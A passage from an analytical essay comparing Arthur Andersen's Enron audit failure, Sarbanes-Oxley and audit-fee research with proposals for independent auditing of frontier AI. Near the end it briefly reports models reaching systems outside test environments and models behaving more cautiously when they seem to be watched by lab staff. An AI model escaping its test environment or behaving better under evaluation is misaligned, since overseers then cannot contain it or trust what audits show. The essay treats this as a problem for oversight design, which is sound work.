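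The Court sent the case back rather than acquitting Andersen, so prosecutors could have tried the firm again with better jury instructions. The Court did not rule on the audits, though in a footnote it repeated the view of Andersen's own experts that combining the Raptors was a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules.

A second jury might well have found that Andersen foresaw an SEC proceeding, given Temple's notes and the fact that Duncan knew about the SEC's letter when he called his meeting. It is less clear whether anyone knew they were doing wrong, because staff did the shredding in the open and many seem to have assumed that a lawyer had approved it. Little of the firm was left to prosecute, and the Justice Department dropped the case in November 2005. The next month a judge let Duncan withdraw his guilty plea, which had rested on the same statute, and prosecutors dropped the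 charge against him too. In 2008, without admitting or denying the allegation, he settled a civil case in which the SEC said he had been reckless in approving Enron's accounts.

### What destroyed Andersen

At the start of 2002 Andersen had about 28,000 partners and employees in the United States and audited some 2,300 public companies, 17% of the total. An SEC rule barred accounting firms convicted of a felony from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver. After the verdict Andersen agreed to stop these audits by 31 August and surrendered its licences. By then it had fewer than 3,000 people in the country, most of them collecting debts, cancelling leases and defending lawsuits. Many of the other 25,000 had followed their clients to rival firms, so not everyone who lost a job at Andersen became unemployed.

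Rusty Hardin, who led Andersen's defence, suggests in *Lawyer for a Lost Cause* that the indictment destroyed the firm and the verdict only confirmed it. This makes sense because a manufacturer under indictment can keep selling its products, but a company that stayed with Andersen risked the SEC no longer accepting its auditor's opinion. The verdict then removed any remaining chance of recovery. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* acknowledges that many problems contributed to Andersen's end but finds a clear causal link between the conviction and the firm's inability to audit public companies.

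Andersen was already in serious trouble before the indictment became public. It had admitted to the shredding in January, and Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had already dropped it as their auditor. Two rivals, Deloitte and Ernst & Young, had broken off merger talks for fear of inheriting its legal liabilities. Andersen had paid $110 million over its audits of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and faced claims for hundreds of millions more over a failed Baptist foundation in Arizona. Ten days after the verdict, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed a fraud larger than Enron's.

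Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, goes much further in Andersen's favour, arguing that the firm's destruction rested on "a theory unsupported by facts". That is hard to reconcile with the Raptors. Still, a smaller Andersen might have survived under Volcker's plan, which would have separated auditing from consulting and replaced the firm's leaders. The plan depended on the Justice Department not prosecuting and on enough partners being willing to stay. The indictment probably turned a steep decline into a collapse, but the old Andersen was unlikely to survive even without it.

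The firm's collapse led many lawyers to think that charging any large company could destroy it. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested this by tracking publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found that none failed because of its conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 companies, 36 were still in business and listed on the same exchange, 11 had merged or been taken over on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

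Markoff's study is good evidence against treating every company like Andersen, but it cannot show that Andersen would have survived. Markoff makes an exception for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and an auditor is about as clear an example as there could be. Prosecutors may also have been more willing to convict companies they expected to survive, which would make convictions look safer than they are.

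### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, about six weeks after the verdict. One of its new offences, 18 U.S.C. 1519, covers anyone who knowingly destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation, including one they only expect. It carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that one person persuaded another. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that most prosecutors would now use this offence, so the meaning of "corruptly persuades" no longer mattered much. *Significant Meaninglessness*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes its title from this point and suggests that the Andersen ruling may prove "a very important meaningless decision". Another new offence punishes auditors who fail to keep their working papers for five years.

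Congress also closed the gap in section 1512. A new subsection, 1512(c), punishes anyone who personally and corruptly destroys documents to keep them from an official proceeding, and anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" one. Prosecutors later used the second part against hundreds of people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that this part applies only to people who impair, or try to impair, the records, objects or other things used in a proceeding. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the subsection's origin in the Enron scandal.

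The act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit, which Andersen had done for Enron. Auditors may still do tax work if the company's audit committee approves it first. The committee, made up entirely of independent directors, must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor, although the money still comes from the company.

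Some of the new rules would have made little difference at Enron. The partner leading an audit must now step down from that role after five years, but Duncan had led Enron's audit only since 1997, so he could still have signed off on the accounts for 2000. An audit firm must also stop auditing a client for a year if one of its auditors leaves to become that client's chief accounting officer, but Causey had left Andersen long before he took that job at Enron.

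The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some writers would like to copy for AI. Until then the large accounting firms had reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its members, and public companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee. Landsman recounts that the accounting profession blocked the first candidate to chair the board, who had a reputation as a serious reformer, and that the dispute helped force the SEC's chairman out of office.

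## Whether fees captured Andersen, and the comparison with AI auditing

Congress restricted auditors' consulting work in 2002 on the theory that Enron's fees had captured Andersen, so that its audits served Enron instead of the people who relied on its opinion.

The theory combines two mechanisms, the fear of losing a client and self-review. An auditor that refuses to sign can lose the account to a rival, and an auditor that helped design a transaction can't object to it without admitting its own mistake. A ban on consulting deals with self-review, but the auditor can still lose its audit fee. Paying auditors out of a common fund removes the fear of losing that fee, but an auditor that also gave advice would still be judging its own work.

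### How much Enron mattered to Andersen

Andersen took in about $9 billion a year worldwide, so the $52 million that Enron paid it in 2000 was roughly 0.6% of its revenue, which seems too little to risk the rest of its business for. Judge Frank Easterbrook had argued in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* in 1990 that one client's fees could not approach what an accounting firm would lose if people thought it would hide that client's fraud. Andersen's fate suggests he was right about the size of the loss, but the risk of it did not deter the firm.

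The capture claim therefore has to be about the Houston office. Enron was that office's largest client, and Duncan's position in the firm depended on it. He and the other Houston partners stood to gain if Enron stayed and bought more services. If the accounts turned out to be false, the loss would come later and would fall on every partner in the firm. (Figures for how much of the Houston partners' pay depended on Enron would make this argument much stronger.)

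The "intelligent gambling" email about the February 2001 meeting also recorded a discussion of fees. The partners thought Enron might one day pay them $100 million a year, and decided that the amount did not matter as long as the type of work was acceptable. The email does not show that anyone approved a particular entry to get that business. Bass's removal at Enron's request the next month is better evidence that fees captured Andersen. But senior partners outside Houston also backed keeping Enron as a client, and they had much less to lose if it left.

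The evidence that reviewing its own advice compromised Andersen is stronger than the evidence that fees did, partly because it does not depend on anyone's pay. Andersen earned little from advising Enron on the Raptors, but once it had given that advice, it could not tell Enron that the Raptors hedged nothing without condemning its own work.

### What studies of audit fees found

Enron alone cannot show whether fees usually sway auditors. Researchers could not study the question properly until 2001, when a new SEC rule made companies publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services.

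Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used the first of these disclosures, from about 3,000 companies. They looked for signs that managers had manipulated profits. One sign was a profit that only just reached analysts' forecasts. Another was unusually large accruals, the part of profit that has not arrived as cash:

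accruals = reported profit − cash from operations

Some accruals are normal, since a growing company has more unpaid invoices. Researchers estimate the normal amount from factors like sales growth and equipment, and treat the rest as the managers' choice. Companies where non-audit work made up a larger share of the auditor's fees had more of these unexplained accruals and more often narrowly met the forecasts.

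Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the analysis. Their main change was to adjust for each company's profitability as well, because a very good or very bad year can produce unusual accruals without any manipulation. They found no systematic evidence that non-audit fees had compromised auditors.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied "going concern" warnings, which an auditor must include in its opinion when it doubts that a client can survive the next year. Clients hate these warnings, so a captured auditor should be reluctant to give them. Among companies in financial distress, the researchers found no significant link between non-audit fees and the chance of a warning. This is a more direct test of auditors than accruals are, because auditors themselves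 decide whether to give the warning, but it is weak evidence about Enron, which looked highly profitable until its last few months.

*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) comes closest to testing the argument about Houston. It compared the size of each client with the size of the local office that audited it. The large audit firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that were large relative to the office, apparently to protect their reputations, so Enron would be an exception if it captured the Houston office.

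Two other studies used restatements, which are better evidence that an audit went wrong. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used fee data for 1995 to 2000 from the large audit firms. It found no significant link between restatements and fees for internal audit or for designing financial computer systems, two services Congress had just banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often. But restatements were more common among companies that paid their auditor more for a miscellaneous group of other services, which would probably include advice like Andersen's on the Raptors.

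Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, counted restatements at about 1,000 large public companies between 1997 and 2001. After adjusting for size, region, industry and year, they found that Andersen's clients did not restate significantly more often than its rivals' clients. This is good evidence that Andersen was not unusually bad, at least judging by the errors that came to light, though the count gives a minor correction the same weight as Enron's. It is not evidence that the auditee-pays model works, because Andersen's rivals also depended on fees from the companies they audited.

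Because every American public company pays its own auditor, all of these studies could compare auditors paid more with auditors paid less, but not with auditors paid by someone else. They also mostly measured what clients were already paying. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2014 study by Causholli and others, which found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy more services in future. If the hope of future business sways auditors, the $100 million that Andersen's partners had in mind may matter more than the $52 million they were getting.

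Raji and colleagues draw their evidence on who should pay auditors from other kinds of inspection. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose lenient ones. Emissions-testing garages with more to sell to car owners were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

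The trial shows that auditors can do much better when the company under audit has less power over them. Raji and colleagues present it as a test of changing who pays auditors, but it also changed who chose them and who checked their work, so it does not show that changing the payer alone would be enough.

### What AI governance writers take from Enron

Enron probably became the usual example because its story is easy to tell. The audit and consulting fees it paid Andersen for 2000 are public and nearly equal. Congressional investigators and prosecutors published Andersen's internal emails, which outsiders rarely see after an audit fails. Andersen then collapsed, and Congress created a regulator that other industries could copy.

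Raji and colleagues write that many people blame the reckless accounting partly on the fees Enron paid Andersen and Andersen's fear of losing them. They conclude that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. The Gujarat trial supports that conclusion better than Enron does.

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) add formulaic auditing standards and a lack of expertise and resources among those who oversaw the auditor. The 3% rule is a good example of a formulaic standard. The point about expertise is less convincing if it refers to Enron's audit committee, whose chairman was a former accounting professor. They also write that the auditors failed to "uncover and report" the fraud, but Andersen did not need to uncover the Raptors because it had helped to design them.

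*What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Winecoff, 2024) puts more weight on personal ties. Enron and Andersen staff celebrated birthdays in the office and went on holiday together. Winecoff warns that because AI auditing has no professional standards, AI companies could buy "audit washing", reviews that look independent but miss serious problems. Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing and argue that governments should require AI audits, set standards for them and oversee the auditors.

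The most detailed proposals come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. By frontier AI auditing they mean third-party checks on leading developers' safety and security claims and practices, using information that is not public. They identify both mechanisms at Andersen: it audited work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives rewarded keeping clients happy. They discuss several safeguards, some of which would have done little at Enron:

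| Safeguard | Likely effect at Enron |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosing the auditor's financial ties | Small. Enron published its 2000 fees in early 2001 and nothing changed. |
| Cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client | Small. Causey had left Andersen long before he became chief accounting officer. |
| A limit on one client's share of the auditor's fees, typically 10% or 15% | None. Enron's share was under 1%. |
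| Restrictions on non-audit work | Large. Andersen could not have advised on the Raptors. |
| Payment by someone other than the client | Possibly large, if Enron also lost the power to choose its auditor. |
| An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB | Possibly large. An inspector might have noticed that the audit team had gone against the firm's own experts. |

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, industry-wide levies and business customers as sources that could pay instead, but do not choose among them. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. There is little evidence on how well any of these options would work, so Brundage and colleagues ask for research, and for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

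Philanthropists already pay for some of this work, and governments fund their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. But an evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer to give it access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may hold back criticism to keep their access to future models. A developer can therefore pressure an evaluator through access, much as Enron could pressure Andersen through fees.

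### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes the terms as self-policing.

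Enron formally had all four layers: internal controls, an internal audit (which Andersen largely ran), an outside auditor and an audit committee of directors. The accord could still do some good, but a developer could have every layer and be no better protected by them than Enron's shareholders were.

The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may start before those standards exist, and the developers will write the standards themselves.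 There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the accord leaves out the most important details: who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One of Avani Desai's examples is an evaluator that reviews controls it helped to design, which is the self-review problem again. Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would probably gain from stricter rules. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) presents rules as a way to protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Neither firm is neutral about how much auditing the world needs, but the gaps Desai lists are real.

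By August 2026, state and federal lawmakers who wanted more than pledges were proposing third-party auditors for advanced AI (Whitford, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). An Illinois law signed in July, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It is the first state law to do so. Its main advantage over the accord is that a developer cannot simply stop being audited after a bad result. However, the 1933 law made audits compulsory too, and Enron's still failed. Whether the Illinois audits work will depend largely on who picks the auditors and who inspects their work.

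### How far the comparison holds

AI auditors will probably fear losing a client more than Andersen did, since Andersen had many other clients and could have survived without Enron. If an AI auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the accord and earned the same from each, each would provide about 17% of its revenue, which is above both of the usual limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit for this reason, or that auditors may need to take on other kinds of work.

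AI auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Many experts own shares in the developers or used to work for them, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, but that people who recently worked there could still do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

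Putting auditors inside the companies has its own risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and offered evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters, which supports that worry. But outsiders with little access would miss a great deal, so it is probably better to rotate the auditors than to keep them out.

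AI auditors also have fewer rules to rely on. Once the facts about Chewco were out, it was clear that it fell short of the 3% rule. An auditor can point to a rule like that when resisting a client. Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a developer could choose the more lenient one without anyone breaking a rule.

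It will also be harder to find out which AI auditors were wrong. Eisenberg and Macey compared Andersen with its rivals using restatements, which give the year and amount of an error. Brundage and colleagues liken financial statements to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. But developers have no established practice of correcting old system cards in a way that lets outsiders score the auditor. Accidents help a little, because they can show that a control failed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, for example, have all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. But a model that has caused no accident so far may still be unsafe.

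AI auditors also face a problem that Andersen never had, because a model's answers can change depending on who seems to be asking. Enron's managers could hide papers, but what the papers said was the same for every reader. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. An auditor may therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do.

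Independence would not solve this, nor would it have solved all of Enron's problems. An independent auditor might have stopped the Raptors, but independence alone would not have revealed Chewco's hidden cash reserve. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. They do not think anyone can perform an audit at that level yet.
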